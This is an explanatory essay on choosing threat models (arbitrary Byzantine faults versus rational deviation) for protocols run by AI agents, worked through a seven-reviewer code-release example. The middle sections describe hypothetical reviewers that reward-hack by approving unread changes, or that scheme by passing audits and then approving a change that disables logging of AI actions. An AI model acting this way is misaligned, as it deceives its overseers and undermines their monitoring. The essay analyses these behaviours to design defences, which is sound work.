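# Arbitrary faults or rational deviation: choosing a threat model for protocols with misaligned AI agents

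## Two assumptions about agents that break the rules

A protocol is a set of rules for a task that several participants share. It specifies what each participant should send, check and decide, and how their results combine into one outcome. Computer scientists write protocols for the redundant processors in an aircraft, and economists write them for auctions and votes and call them mechanisms. The participants may also be AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that read material, form judgements and act with little supervision.

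Any participant may break the rules, so a designer needs a threat model, which is a stated assumption about how participants may misbehave. Two such assumptions have long histories. Specialists in fault tolerance assume that a limited number of participants may do anything, while specialists in mechanism design assume that every participant may break the rules, but only when it gains from this. The choice between these assumptions affects how many agents a system needs, how many of them must agree, and whether audits and penalties help.

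### Seven reviewers and a release rule

Suppose a company uses seven AI agents to review changes to its live software, the version its customers are using. Each agent reads every proposed change and casts one vote to approve or reject it. A change goes live once it has five approvals. Five is the quorum, the number of matching votes needed for a decision to count. Three reviewers can therefore block a change, either by rejecting it or by not voting. Later, the company audits some of the votes by having an engineer with more time work through the change and determine whether the vote was right. The audit comes too late to stop the release, but the company can still attach consequences to the result, such as replacing the reviewer.

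This arrangement can fail by releasing a harmful change or by blocking a good one. A stricter quorum makes the first failure rarer and the second more common. A single faulty reviewer could block every good change if the company required all seven approvals, and could release anything if it required only one.

Three properties help describe these failures more exactly: safety, liveness and validity. The first two terms go back to Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). Safety means that nothing forbidden is ever decided. Here, it requires that no change goes live with fewer than five genuine approvals, and that two of the company's servers never act on different results for the same change. Liveness means that a decision eventually arrives. Validity means that the decision is correct by the standard of the task, which agreement among the voters does not guarantee.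 If five reviewers overlook the same flaw, the decision can satisfy safety and liveness and still give customers a harmful change.

### What a guarantee rests on

Any proof that a protocol has such properties depends on what the designer assumed about misbehaviour. Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, gives a small example. A group of soldiers must all attack or all retreat, and they can communicate only by messages. Up to t of them may crash, meaning that they stop sending messages at some point but never send false ones. In the first round, each soldier tells all the others whether he prefers to attack or retreat. For t more rounds, everyone passes on everything he has heard. A soldier then attacks if he has heard of any preference for attack, and otherwise retreats.

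This works as long as the soldiers move in step with a common clock. It would fail if news of a preference for attack reached one surviving soldier but not another. A soldier who hears the news before the final round has time to pass it on. If he first hears it in the final round, it has come through a chain of t + 1 different soldiers. At most t soldiers crash, so at least one soldier in the chain does not crash, and he sends the news to everyone.

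Now suppose that one soldier lies and all the honest soldiers want to retreat, with t = 1, so there are two rounds. In the second round, the liar tells one comrade that somebody preferred to attack, but doesn't tell the others. That comrade attacks while the rest retreat. The rules and the number of faulty soldiers are the same as before, and only the assumption about what a faulty soldier may do has changed.

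Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, point out that a protocol may survive tests against every attack its designer thought of and still fall to a subtler one. They conclude that designers need proofs that hold for every strategy the threat model allows. Designers therefore still have to decide what the threat model should allow.

### Arbitrary faults, up to a fixed number

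An arbitrary fault is any departure from the protocol, whatever its cause, including coordinated lies by several faulty participants. The designer sets a fault bound, f, which is the largest number of arbitrarily faulty participants the protocol is guaranteed to withstand.

The idea came from aircraft computing. According to Lamport's later note on the work, researchers on SIFT, a project at the institute SRI to build a fault-tolerant computer for aircraft, had formulated the problem before he joined them. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) stated it precisely in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. Each of several processors holds a private value, such as a clock reading. An unknown subset of the processors is faulty, and a faulty processor may report different values to different colleagues. The sound processors must still agree on a single list of values, with the correct entry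 for every sound processor. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved that this is possible only if fewer than a third of the processors are faulty, unless some form of signature prevents processors from altering the messages they relay.

Two years later, *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) retold the problem as a story about generals around a besieged city, some of them traitors who "may do anything they wish". Lamport wanted a story because he had noticed how much attention the one about dining philosophers had brought to another problem. Computer scientists have called arbitrary faults Byzantine ever since the paper appeared.

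The assumption doesn't specify what causes a fault, so one voting scheme can cover both a burnt-out chip and a saboteur. The cause still matters for some components, such as signatures. A signature that only has to withstand random malfunctions is easy to make, but one that has to withstand an intelligent forger requires cryptography. Lamport complains in his note that most engineers missed this distinction, ruled out signatures as too expensive, and used four processors to withstand one fault when three would have been enough. A threat model that is too pessimistic can therefore lead engineers to build in more redundancy than they need.

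Halpern's survey explains that a malicious agent's payoffs are hard to write down, because it might want to delay a decision or cause disagreement, and nobody can say how much it values either. Researchers in distributed computing therefore chose guarantees that don't require knowing those payoffs.

This tradition's weakness is its treatment of validity. Besides agreement, Lamport and colleagues wanted to guarantee that a few traitors could not lead the loyal generals into a bad plan, but they chose not to define a bad plan. They reasoned that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, and in that case neither option counts as bad. That is reasonable when the generals' opinions are the only basis for judging a plan, but it does not apply to software, where a change that deletes customer records is harmful however evenly the reviewers are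 split.

### Deviation for gain

Mechanism design starts with participants' motives. A participant's utility function assigns a number to every conceivable outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the participant prefers (Hurwicz, 2007, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*). A rational deviation is a departure from the protocol that a participant makes because it raises its own utility. The designer assumes that agents deviate only for this reason, but sets no limit on how many do.

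Economists came to study rational deviation because people who know something a planner does not may profit by misreporting it. In 1960 Leonid Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a rule fixed beforehand assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007), Hurwicz added incentive compatibility in 1972, and Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson did much to develop the theory further. A protocol is incentive compatible if each rational participant does best to follow it. Following it is then an equilibrium, meaning that no participant gains by being the only one to deviate.

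*Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) distinguishes the temptation to report dishonestly from the temptation to disobey where nobody can see. An AI code reviewer could face both, since it can misstate what it found and skip reading the code.

Myerson gives a numerical example of a rational deviation. An object is worth either $0 or $80 to its seller and either $20 or $100 to a buyer, with equal probability, and each side knows only its own value. A mediator asks both for their values and has them trade at the midpoint whenever the buyer's is higher. A seller who values the object at $0 and says so gets $10 from one kind of buyer and $50 from the other, or $30 on average. If he claims $80 instead, he sells only to the $100 buyer, but at $90, and averages $45, so every seller in his position should lie.

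The designer can fix this by changing the rule. Under Myerson's amended plan, the seller gets $33.33 whether he lies or is honest, so he no longer gains by lying. The drawback is that a worthwhile trade falls through one time in twelve. Myerson doesn't need to know how many sellers are greedy, because the argument holds even if all of them are.

The argument depends on which moves the designer has considered. Hurwicz rejected the common claim that an equilibrium enforces itself, because the claim covers only "legal" strategies, those that the rules provide for. A participant may do better with an illegal one. The seven reviewers' legal moves are to approve and to reject. If a reviewer can also edit the audit records, a proof that it does better by voting honestly than dishonestly is not enough, because the proof leaves out the option of editing the records.

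### Why neither assumption covers the other

The arbitrary-fault assumption covers rational deviation by a single agent, because an agent that may do anything may also do whatever serves its interests. *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems* (Ford and Böhme, 2019) accordingly draws rational behaviour as a region inside Byzantine behaviour. This picture is wrong for a population, because it omits the fault bound, which limits how many agents may be faulty.

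By the 1980 result, a protocol for a thousand agents can withstand at most 333 arbitrary faults without signatures. If each agent could save effort by skipping a check, all thousand would have a reason to skip it, and the guarantee would no longer hold once more than 333 did, even if none were broken or malicious. Aiyer and colleagues made this objection about services whose computers belong to many different owners, arguing that no bound on faults is tenable where everyone may profit by deviating. Halpern's *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) cites studies that found widespread free riding on Gnutella, a file-sharing network where almost 70 per cent of users shared no files.

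The rational assumption can also fail because of a single agent. Halpern imagines a group at a bargaining table. If everyone stays, each gets 2; if anyone leaves, the leavers get 1 and those who remain get 0. No agent or coalition gains by leaving, so staying is an equilibrium even against large coalitions. Yet if one agent in a thousand leaves, perhaps through a malfunction, the payoff of the other 999 falls from 2 to 0. The agent that leaves also loses, so the rational assumption excludes this case and offers the others no protection against it.

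Acting "against its own interest" always means acting against the interest that the designer wrote down for the agent. On the file-sharing network Gnutella, the top 1 per cent of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of all responses, with no obvious gain and some legal risk. Halpern suggests that the people running them may simply have enjoyed being the providers. Ford and Böhme describe a less friendly case, in which an attacker bets heavily in an outside market that a cryptocurrency will lose value, then breaks the currency with a move that loses money inside it. The move looks like an arbitrary fault to the currency's designers, but anyone who can see the bets can tell that it is ordinary profit-seeking.

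From this Ford and Böhme argue, in what they call a rough and informal sketch, that assuming rationality adds no security to a system that anyone can join anonymously. They exempt closed groups of identified members, and the company's seven reviewers are such a group. But the exemption depends on lawsuits and police, which deter people, and the company would have to find a penalty that works on an AI agent. Even if the exemption holds, a utility function that covers only the reviewers' votes and audits may leave out the payoff that matters. Aiyer and colleagues responded to the two gaps with a mixed model, which allows for both arbitrary faults and rational deviations at once.

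### Three kinds of misbehaving reviewer

A buggy agent departs from the protocol by mistake. Suppose a change sets the time limit on card payments to 30, but the new code counts in milliseconds where the old code counted in seconds. The reviewer reads the limit as 30 seconds and approves the change, and payments begin to fail. The protocol required the reviewer to approve only harmless changes, so the approval is an arbitrary fault even though the reviewer gained nothing from it. A fault bound seems to suit this case as long as few reviewers err together. If all seven reviewers run on the same model, they may well misread the same line, which would be a common-cause error.

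Reward hacking means scoring well on a task's measure in ways its designers did not intend. Suppose the company trains its reviewers on marks that developers give each review, and busy developers give high marks to quick approvals with a polite remark about variable names. A reviewer learns to write such approvals and stops tracing what the changes do. This resembles rational deviation with the mark as the utility. Because all seven reviewers were trained on the same marks, they may all do this, which would exceed a fault bound of one or two.

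Scheming means hiding misaligned aims and behaving well in order to advance those aims later. For example, a reviewer might secretly aim to act without supervision. It votes soundly and passes every audit for months, because a good record keeps it in place. It then approves a change that switches off the logging of AI agents' actions in one part of the system, and gives a plausible explanation. The vote is a rational deviation by the reviewer's own utility, but the designer does not know that utility and cannot easily set a penalty that would deter it. Aiyer and colleagues count a participant that pursues an unknown utility as Byzantine, which would count the schemer toward the fault bound. The company would then have to say how many of its seven reviewers might share the aim, and it could not work that out from good voting records.

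## Designing for arbitrary faults: how many agents and how many votes

A designer who assumes arbitrary faults has to supply one number, the fault bound f, and can then calculate the number of agents, n, and the quorum, q. In *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990), Schneider explains that engineers typically choose the bound from statistics on component reliability. He considers a bound more useful in one respect than a measure such as the average time between failures, because it makes explicit what has to hold for the system to work. Suppose the company wants its design to withstand two faulty reviewers, so f = 2.

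### From the fault bound to the quorum

The requirements on the number of agents and votes are strictest when the company has no single trusted vote counter. Suppose each server collects votes directly from the reviewers. Two proposed changes, X and Y, rewrite the same lines of code, so only one can become release 12. Each reviewer may vote for one of them, and a server installs whichever change reaches the quorum. A sound reviewer, one that follows the protocol, sends the same vote to every server. A faulty reviewer may send one server a vote for X and another a vote for Y, or send nothing.

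Liveness sets an upper limit on the quorum. If f reviewers never vote, a server receives only n − f votes, so q can be at most n − f.

Safety sets a lower limit on q. Any two groups of q reviewers out of the same n share at least 2q − n members. Up to f of these shared members may be faulty and may have voted for both X and Y. If the groups share at least f + 1 members, at least one shared member is sound and voted only once, so X and Y cannot both have reached the quorum. Safety therefore requires 2q − n ≥ f + 1.

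Both conditions can hold only if the largest quorum that liveness permits, q = n − f, is also large enough for safety. Substituting this value into the safety condition gives n − 2f ≥ f + 1, or n ≥ 3f + 1. With exactly 3f + 1 agents, the only quorum size that meets both conditions is q = 2f + 1.

For f = 2, this means seven reviewers and a quorum of five. Any two groups of five share at least three members, and at most two of those are faulty, so at least one is sound. If the company lowered the quorum to four and the five sound reviewers split three to two in favour of X, the two faulty reviewers could vote for X on one server and Y on another. The first server would count five votes for X and the second four for Y, so the two would install different software. A quorum of six would prevent this, but two silent reviewers could then stop every release. With only six reviewers, no quorum size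 would work. A server could wait for at most four votes, because two reviewers might stay silent, and two groups of four may share only two members, both of whom could be faulty.

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) explains why n must be greater than 3f. A server that has heard from n − f participants cannot tell whether the missing f are broken or just slow. If they are slow, all f faulty participants may be among those that answered, leaving only n − 2f sound answers. The sound answers must outnumber the faulty ones, so n − 2f must be greater than f. Seven reviewers can therefore withstand two faults, and adding an eighth or ninth would not raise that limit, because withstanding three faults takes ten.

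### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance

A quorum of five prevents contradictory releases, but it doesn't guarantee a release. If the sound reviewers split three to two and the faulty ones stay silent, neither change reaches five votes. Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance (PBFT), the protocol Castro and Liskov published in 1999, avoids such splits by having one participant propose and the others check.

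PBFT runs copies of a service, called replicas, on several machines. The replicas start in the same state and are deterministic, meaning that the same requests in the same order always produce the same results. The non-faulty replicas therefore stay identical as long as they agree on the order of requests. One replica, the primary, proposes the order, and the rest are backups. Suppose seven replicas each keep a copy of the company's release log, and the primary proposes change X for release 12.

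1. In the pre-prepare phase, the primary sends its proposal to all six backups, together with a digest of X, a short code that in practice no other text shares. A backup accepts the proposal unless it has already accepted a different change for release 12 from this primary.
2. In the prepare phase, each backup that accepted tells all the other replicas. A replica that holds the proposal and four matching prepare messages knows that five of the seven support X. By the overlap argument, nobody can collect the same evidence for Y under this primary, even if the primary proposed X to some backups and Y to others.
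3. In the commit phase, each replica that holds this evidence announces the fact to all the others. A replica that has five such announcements, counting its own, carries out the release once it has finished all earlier ones.

The third phase guards against the primary failing. If only one replica had collected its evidence for X when the primary stopped, and it installed X at once, the other replicas might choose a new primary and assign Y to release 12. To prevent this, a replica installs X only after receiving five commit messages, because these show that a quorum holds the evidence. When the backups have waited too long for the primary, they move to a new one, which must first gather reports from five replicas, at least one of which is sound and holds the evidence for X.

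The new primary cannot just follow the majority of these reports. Liskov (2010), in *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, points out that as many as 2f replicas may report the wrong change, f faulty replicas and f non-faulty ones that the old primary misled. With f = 2, four of the five reports could be wrong. Because "we can trust the group but not the individuals", as Liskov puts it, PBFT relies on certificates, which are sets of matching signed messages from 2f + 1 replicas that anyone can check.

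A user of the service needs only f + 1 matching replies (three here), because at least one must come from a non-faulty replica, and non-faulty replicas reply only after the whole protocol has run.

Safety in PBFT does not depend on timing, so an attacker who delays messages can halt the service but cannot make non-faulty replicas disagree. Liveness requires that message delays do not keep growing forever. Castro and Liskov note that no protocol can guarantee agreement without some timing assumption.

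With seven replicas, one request takes 84 messages (6 pre-prepare, 36 prepare and 42 commit), and the total grows with the square of the number of replicas. Ordinary computers can handle this load. In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002), Castro and Liskov measured a file system that ran on four or seven replicas, and it was between 2 per cent faster and 24 per cent slower than comparable systems without replication.

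AI reviewers fit the scheme less well because they are not deterministic. Two non-faulty reviewers may read the same change and describe different problems or reach different verdicts. PBFT can ensure that every server records the same votes in the same order, but it can't make the reviewers agree.

### When a trusted program counts the votes

The 3f + 1 requirement arises because a faulty participant can tell different things to different listeners. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* shows this with a commander and two lieutenants, where one of the three is a traitor. Suppose the first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the second lieutenant reports that the commander told him to retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which. Because a loyal commander's order must be obeyed, the first lieutenant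 has to attack in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, a lieutenant who hears "retreat" from the commander has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

The argument extends to more generals. If some method let 3m generals withstand m traitors, three generals could use it by each simulating m of the generals. Three generals could then withstand one traitor, which is impossible.

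Signatures remove this difficulty, because the second lieutenant can no longer invent an order that the commander never signed. Lamport and colleagues proved that generals with unforgeable signatures can withstand any number of traitors, provided they can detect when a message is missing. They cannot detect this on a network with unpredictable delays, so the one-third limit returns. The research blog Decentralized Thoughts (2021) adds that the tolerance for any number of traitors applies only to a weaker kind of agreement, in which participants need not be able to prove to outsiders what they agreed.

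A trusted counter is a simpler way to remove the difficulty. One ordinary program receives every vote, records one vote per reviewer and announces the result. A reviewer can still vote wrongly, but it cannot send different votes to different servers. Schneider shows that 2f + 1 replicas are then enough to tolerate f faults, with the majority answer as the result, because f + 1 correct answers outnumber f wrong ones. Tolerating two faulty reviewers therefore takes five reviewers in total, and tolerating three takes seven.

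Many AI systems already contain such a counter, since the agents report to the ordinary program that runs them. If the company's release program is such a counter, its quorum of five no longer follows from the overlap argument. The company instead chooses a quorum according to which mistake it considers worse, as the following figures for seven reviewers show.

| Quorum | Wrong approvals withstood without releasing a harmful change | Missing approvals withstood without blocking a good change | Faulty reviewers withstood with no trusted counter |
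|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

With a counter and seven reviewers, a quorum of four protects equally against releasing a harmful change and blocking a good one. A quorum of five protects better against harmful releases but less well against obstruction. The figures for wrong and missing approvals include honest misjudgements as well as sabotage. If two reviewers refuse to approve anything, a quorum of five requires all the others to approve, so a single mistaken rejection will block a good change.

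Schneider's result assumes that every sound replica receives the same requests. If an AI agent writes a change and sends it to the reviewers itself, it could show a harmless version to five of them and release a different one. The company can prevent this by requiring each vote to include a digest of the exact text the reviewer read. The reviewers must also be unable to alter the counter, which would otherwise be a single point of failure.

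If the company doesn't want to rely on one machine, it can run the counting program under PBFT on four servers, which tolerates one faulty server. The reviewers are then users of the service, and Castro and Liskov prove that non-faulty servers stay consistent however many users are faulty. Even seven malicious reviewers could not make the non-faulty servers disagree about the tally, though they could still unanimously approve a harmful change. Deterministic programs, for which Castro and Liskov designed PBFT, handle the difficult part of the protocol, and the AI agents only judge the change.

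### What the assumption buys and what it costs

The main benefit is that the designer doesn't need to know why agents misbehave, since the same seven reviewers and five votes cover any two faults, whatever their causes. Schneider considers it prudent for life-critical systems to withstand arbitrary faults, because a design that assumes more about how components fail may itself fail if those assumptions are wrong. He thinks it is enough to assume milder faults for most applications.

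Tolerating arbitrary faults requires more replicas than tolerating crashes. Three replicas can withstand two faults if a broken one always stops and the others can tell that it has. Liskov explains that five are necessary if replicas may crash on a slow network, where a crashed machine looks the same as a slow one. Withstanding two arbitrary faults on the same network requires seven. When each replica is an AI model that reads the whole of a proposed change, running the extra copies can cost far more than sending the extra messages.

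The company also has to justify the bound f = 2, which assumes that no three reviewers will fail on the same change. Castro and Liskov warn that replication brings little benefit when failures are strongly correlated, because exceeding the bound is then almost as likely as a single fault. They suggest giving replicas different software, operating systems, administrators and passwords. For AI reviewers, the greater danger is that a shared model will cause several of them to make the same error.

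The bound is harder to defend over several years, because more than two replicas may well become faulty in that time. In their 2002 paper, Castro and Liskov address this by restoring each replica at regular intervals, even when nobody suspects a fault. The bound then has to hold only within a short window, perhaps a few minutes. Restarting an AI reviewer would clear its working memory, including any malicious instruction it had picked up from something it read, but it would not fix a fault in the model itself, since the restarted reviewer runs the same model.

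### What happens when the participants are AI agents

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose using the classical design for AI systems almost unchanged. At least 3f + 1 AI modules receive the same input, and each proposes an action. Either a separate voting program or PBFT among the modules then settles on one. To keep the modules from sharing errors, deVadoss and Artzt recommend different architectures, training data and suppliers. They also suggest reducing free-form outputs to a small set of options, which makes votes comparable. As a precedent they cite the Space Shuttle, whose four synchronised flight computers could vote out one that disagreed, with a fifth, independent computer in reserve.

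If the design uses a separate voting program that the designer can trust, it needs fewer than the 3f + 1 modules the paper specifies. Tolerating one fault would take three modules rather than four. The paper's example of a self-driving car shows a more serious weakness. Four of the car's five modules identify an object as a plastic bag, one identifies it as a person and votes to brake, and the car drives on. Majority voting treats needless braking and hitting a pedestrian as equally bad errors. The designer could instead let one or two votes stop the car, just as three reviewers can stop a release.

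Experiments can test such designs only against particular kinds of misbehaviour. An agent instructed to disrupt a group follows one strategy, perhaps a poor one, so a group that withstands it might still fail against a better strategy.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, compared how well differently organised teams perform when one agent is faulty. They took six existing systems of two to five agents, all running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, and made one agent in each faulty. In some runs they rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle errors, and in others they inserted errors directly into its messages. Average performance fell by 23.7 per cent in linear teams, where each agent passes its work to the next, and by 10.5 per cent in flat teams, where agents talk as equals. It fell by 5.5 per cent in hierarchical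 teams, where one agent oversees others. Of the four tasks tested, performance fell most on writing code, by 22.6 per cent, compared with 4.7 per cent on translation.

Huang and colleagues attribute the strength of hierarchies to the agent at the top, which sees several versions of an answer and can discard a bad one. But in all six systems, the agent that produced the final result was never faulty. A sound agent at the top acts much like a trusted vote counter, and a team with a faulty overseer might do far worse. The comparison also uses only two systems per structure, and its models are now well out of date.

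Huang and colleagues helped the most vulnerable teams by telling agents to challenge the messages they received and by adding an inspector agent that corrected messages in transit. Together, these remedies recovered up to 96.4 per cent of the lost performance. The inspector was also a non-faulty agent, so this result also depends on at least one component working properly.

Other researchers have left the agreement process itself to AI agents. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), each agent in a group received a random whole number between 0 and 50, and the group had to settle on one of these numbers. In every round, each agent sent a proposal and a short justification to all the others. The game ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. No agent had any reason to prefer one number to another.

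Berdoz and colleagues ran this game 600 times without a single faulty agent, in groups of 4, 8 and 16. Only 41.6 per cent of the runs ended with every agent holding the same valid number. Qwen3-14B, the larger of their two models, succeeded in 67.4 per cent of its runs, and Qwen3-8B in 15.8 per cent. The success rate fell from 46.6 per cent in groups of 4 to 33.3 per cent in groups of 16.

Warning Qwen3-14B agents that malicious agents might be present lowered the share of runs that reached valid agreement from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent, although there were no malicious agents in either case. A company that warns its reviewers about one another may therefore get fewer decisions from them.

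Berdoz and colleagues then took a group of eight honest agents and added between one and four agents instructed to prevent agreement. Valid agreement became even rarer, and nearly all the failures were liveness failures, in which the group ran out of time rather than settling on a wrong value. With four disruptive agents, the stopping rule required eight votes out of twelve, so a single hesitant honest agent could keep the game going. The disruptive agents had to send the same message to everyone, so they could not tell different agents different things, the behavior that makes 3f + 1 agents necessary.

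Both models are small and belong to one family, so the percentages are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. Whatever those systems would score, there is little reason to have a language model negotiate something that a few lines of code can settle with certainty. When no agent is faulty and every message arrives, a program can solve this task in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest number.

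Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report results that seem to break the one-third limit. In their scheme, each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. Zheng and colleagues measured confidence either by asking the model or by training a simple classifier to estimate it from the model's internal activity. With the classifier, and with every agent connected to every other, groups of seven in which six were "Byzantine" reached the right answer every time on both mathematics and safety questions.

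The six agents were weaker models answering as well as they could, so they were not faulty in the theorem's sense. In one set of tests the weaker model was GPT-3.5-turbo and the stronger was GPT-4o-mini; in the other they were LLaMA3-8B and LLaMA3.1-8B. Each set had ten questions, which Zheng and colleagues chose because strong models tended to get them right and weak ones wrong. The experiment shows that confidence can help identify the better model when every agent answers as well as it can, but it gives no evidence that one sound agent can withstand six that may do anything.

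Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested what happens when an agent lies about its confidence. Most of their groups had four strong agents, two weaker ones and one adversary, which gave a weak model's answers and always claimed complete certainty. On commonsense questions, with GPT-5 as the strong model and GPT-4o as the weak one, confidence weighting cut the agents' average accuracy from 69.0 to 14.3 per cent when all seven were connected. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the accuracy of smaller Qwen3 models fell from 61.9 per cent to zero.

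Their alternative, Self-Anchored Consensus, ignores what agents claim about themselves. Each agent scores its own answer and the answers it receives. It discards up to F of those that score lower than its own, starting with the worst, where F is the number of unreliable neighbours the designer expects. It then revises its answer using the rest. The agents also need enough connections for information to keep spreading after each has discarded F messages. On the same commonsense questions, average accuracy stayed at 69.5 per cent.

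This method has a weaker mathematical guarantee than a classical protocol. Lee and colleagues show that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. A kept answer may still be wrong if the agent judges poorly, and they acknowledge that an overconfident agent could discard correct answers and stay wrong. They tested only groups of seven and nine, and only one kind of adversary. An adversary that wrote wrong answers designed to score well would be a harder test.

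Lee and colleagues' most up-to-date experiment grouped four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol with three adversaries and used problems from HMMT-25, another mathematics competition. All four copies solved every problem before any discussion. After six rounds, the majority answer was right on 10 per cent of the problems under confidence weighting and on 93.3 per cent under Self-Anchored Consensus. Four correct answers out of seven are already a majority, as the 2f + 1 rule predicts for f = 3, so a trusted program that counted the first answers would have been right every time. It would have needed seven model calls per problem, whereas six rounds of Lee and colleagues' method take 91 by their formula.

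## Designing for rational deviation: making compliance the better choice

A designer who assumes rational deviation starts from what the agents want and sets no fault bound. The designer writes down each agent's utility, lists the deviations from the protocol that would raise it, and changes the payoffs to remove them. The designer usually has to repeat the last two steps until no profitable deviation remains, because removing one often creates another.

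The aim is an incentive-compatible protocol, one that is in equilibrium because no agent gains by deviating alone. Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, use the standard formal condition, named after the mathematician John Nash. A set of strategies, one for each agent, is a Nash equilibrium if

Uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(σ′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)

for every agent i and every alternative strategy σ′ᵢ. Here Uᵢ is agent i's expected utility, σᵢ is its strategy and σ₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of all the others. A dominant strategy meets a higher standard, because it is at least as good as any alternative whatever the others do. An agent that has one doesn't need to predict anyone else's behaviour.

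### What the company cannot observe

If the company could see whether a reviewer had read a change before approving it, it could simply reward reading. But reading is what economists call a hidden action, meaning conduct that an employer cannot see, and the problem this causes is moral hazard. Facts that only the agent knows, such as how good the reviewer is at finding flaws and what it found, are hidden information, and they cause adverse selection.

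*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that both problems arise among language-model agents. A supervising agent does not see everything its subordinates have read, cannot interpret the numbers inside their models, and may see little of their reasoning. The paper illustrates hidden action with a gold miner who finds $2,000 of gold with probability 2/3 if he works hard and 1/3 if he doesn't, and otherwise finds $500. On a fixed wage he has no reason to work hard, and the employer can expect $1,000. With a $100 bonus for the larger find, working hard raises the miner's expected pay by about $33, which is more than the effort costs him. The employer's expected profit rises to about $1,433.

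Outcomes are weaker evidence about a single reviewer, because a harmful release may be discovered only months later and at least five reviewers will have approved it. The company therefore audits individual votes.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose that reading a change properly costs a reviewer c, measured in its own utility. A reviewer that reads ends up with −c. A reviewer that approves unread saves the effort but takes a risk. The company audits the vote with probability p, the audit exposes the missing work with probability d, and the reviewer then loses L. Its expected utility is −p·d·L. Reading is at least as good as skipping when

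c ≤ p·d·L.

If c = 1, p = 0.1 and d = 0.8, the company exposes 8 per cent of unread approvals, so the penalty must be at least 1/0.08 = 12.5. If the largest available penalty is 5, the company must raise p to at least 1/(0.8 × 5) = 0.25, which means auditing one vote in four. At these minimum values a reviewer is indifferent, so a cautious company would go slightly above them.

The condition resembles a formula that *Law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) traces to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. It sets the fine for an offence at the harm done divided by the probability of catching the offender. In 1968 Gary Becker pointed out that detection is expensive while a larger fine costs society little, so the cheapest policy combines the largest possible fine with rare detection. With a penalty of 125, the company could audit one vote in a hundred. But an offender who already faces the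 maximum penalty has nothing more to lose by doing something worse. If a reviewer faces the same penalty for skipping a change as for tampering with the audit records, the penalty gives it no reason to stop at one offence.

The value of d depends on what the audit examines. The company's engineers check only whether a vote was right. If 5 per cent of changes are harmful, an unread approval is wrong 5 per cent of the time, so d is at most 0.05 and the penalty must be at least 200. To raise d to 0.8, the engineers would have to examine how the reviewer did the work, for instance by checking which files it opened and whether it can explain what the change does. Polinsky and Shavell describe the same advantage in law, where a penalty for storing chemicals in a substandard tank can be smaller than one that applies only if the tank leaks.

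An audit can also wrongly penalize a careful reviewer. If this happens with probability e in each audit, the condition becomes c ≤ p·(d − e)·L, because reviewers who read still risk the penalty. With e = 0.2, the penalty must be at least 16.7.

If the audits covered only approvals, a reviewer could save the same effort by rejecting everything unread, and three such reviewers would block every release. The audits therefore have to cover rejections too.

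| Case | Gain from deviating | Smallest penalty that deters at a 10% audit rate | Audit rate needed if the penalty cannot exceed 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits expose 80% of unread votes | 1 | 12.5 | 25% |
| The same, but audits also blame 20% of careful reviewers | 1 | 16.7 | 33% |
| Audits check only whether the vote was right, and 5% of changes are harmful | 1 | 200 | No rate is enough |
| One change offers a large gain, and audits expose 80% of dishonest votes | 1,000 | 12,500 | No rate is enough |

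### A one-off gain of 1,000

The last row describes a reviewer that would gain 1,000 from one particular change, perhaps because the change would give it lasting access to the company's servers. If the penalty is capped at 5, this reviewer loses only 5 even when detection is certain. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) contains a general version of this result. The penalty has to deter the deviation with the highest ratio of gain to probability of detection, and the required penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. A very hard-to-detect deviation with a moderate gain may therefore need a larger penalty than an easily detected one with a big gain.

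Auditing before the release helps more, because a reviewer that fails the audit also loses the gain. Ignoring effort, the condition for deterrence in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) is that the probability of exposure multiplied by (V + L) is at least V, where V is the gain. With V = 1,000 and L = 5, the company would have to expose 99.5 per cent of attempts. Auditing every change with d = 0.8 would not deter the reviewer, but it would stop four out of five attempts, whatever the motive.

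The company can also reduce the gain from deviating. A reviewer's approval changes the result only if exactly four of the other six approve. If the reviewer puts the chance of this at 1 per cent, its expected gain falls from 1,000 to 10. A penalty of 5 is still too small to deter it, and the voting rule gives no protection against a coalition of five. Ensuring that no single change can grant such access would be more reliable. Another option is to offer agents more for complying, as in proposals for deals with misaligned AIs.

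Even a reviewer that cares about customers has little reason to read carefully if its vote rarely decides the outcome, and adding more reviewers tends to make this worse.

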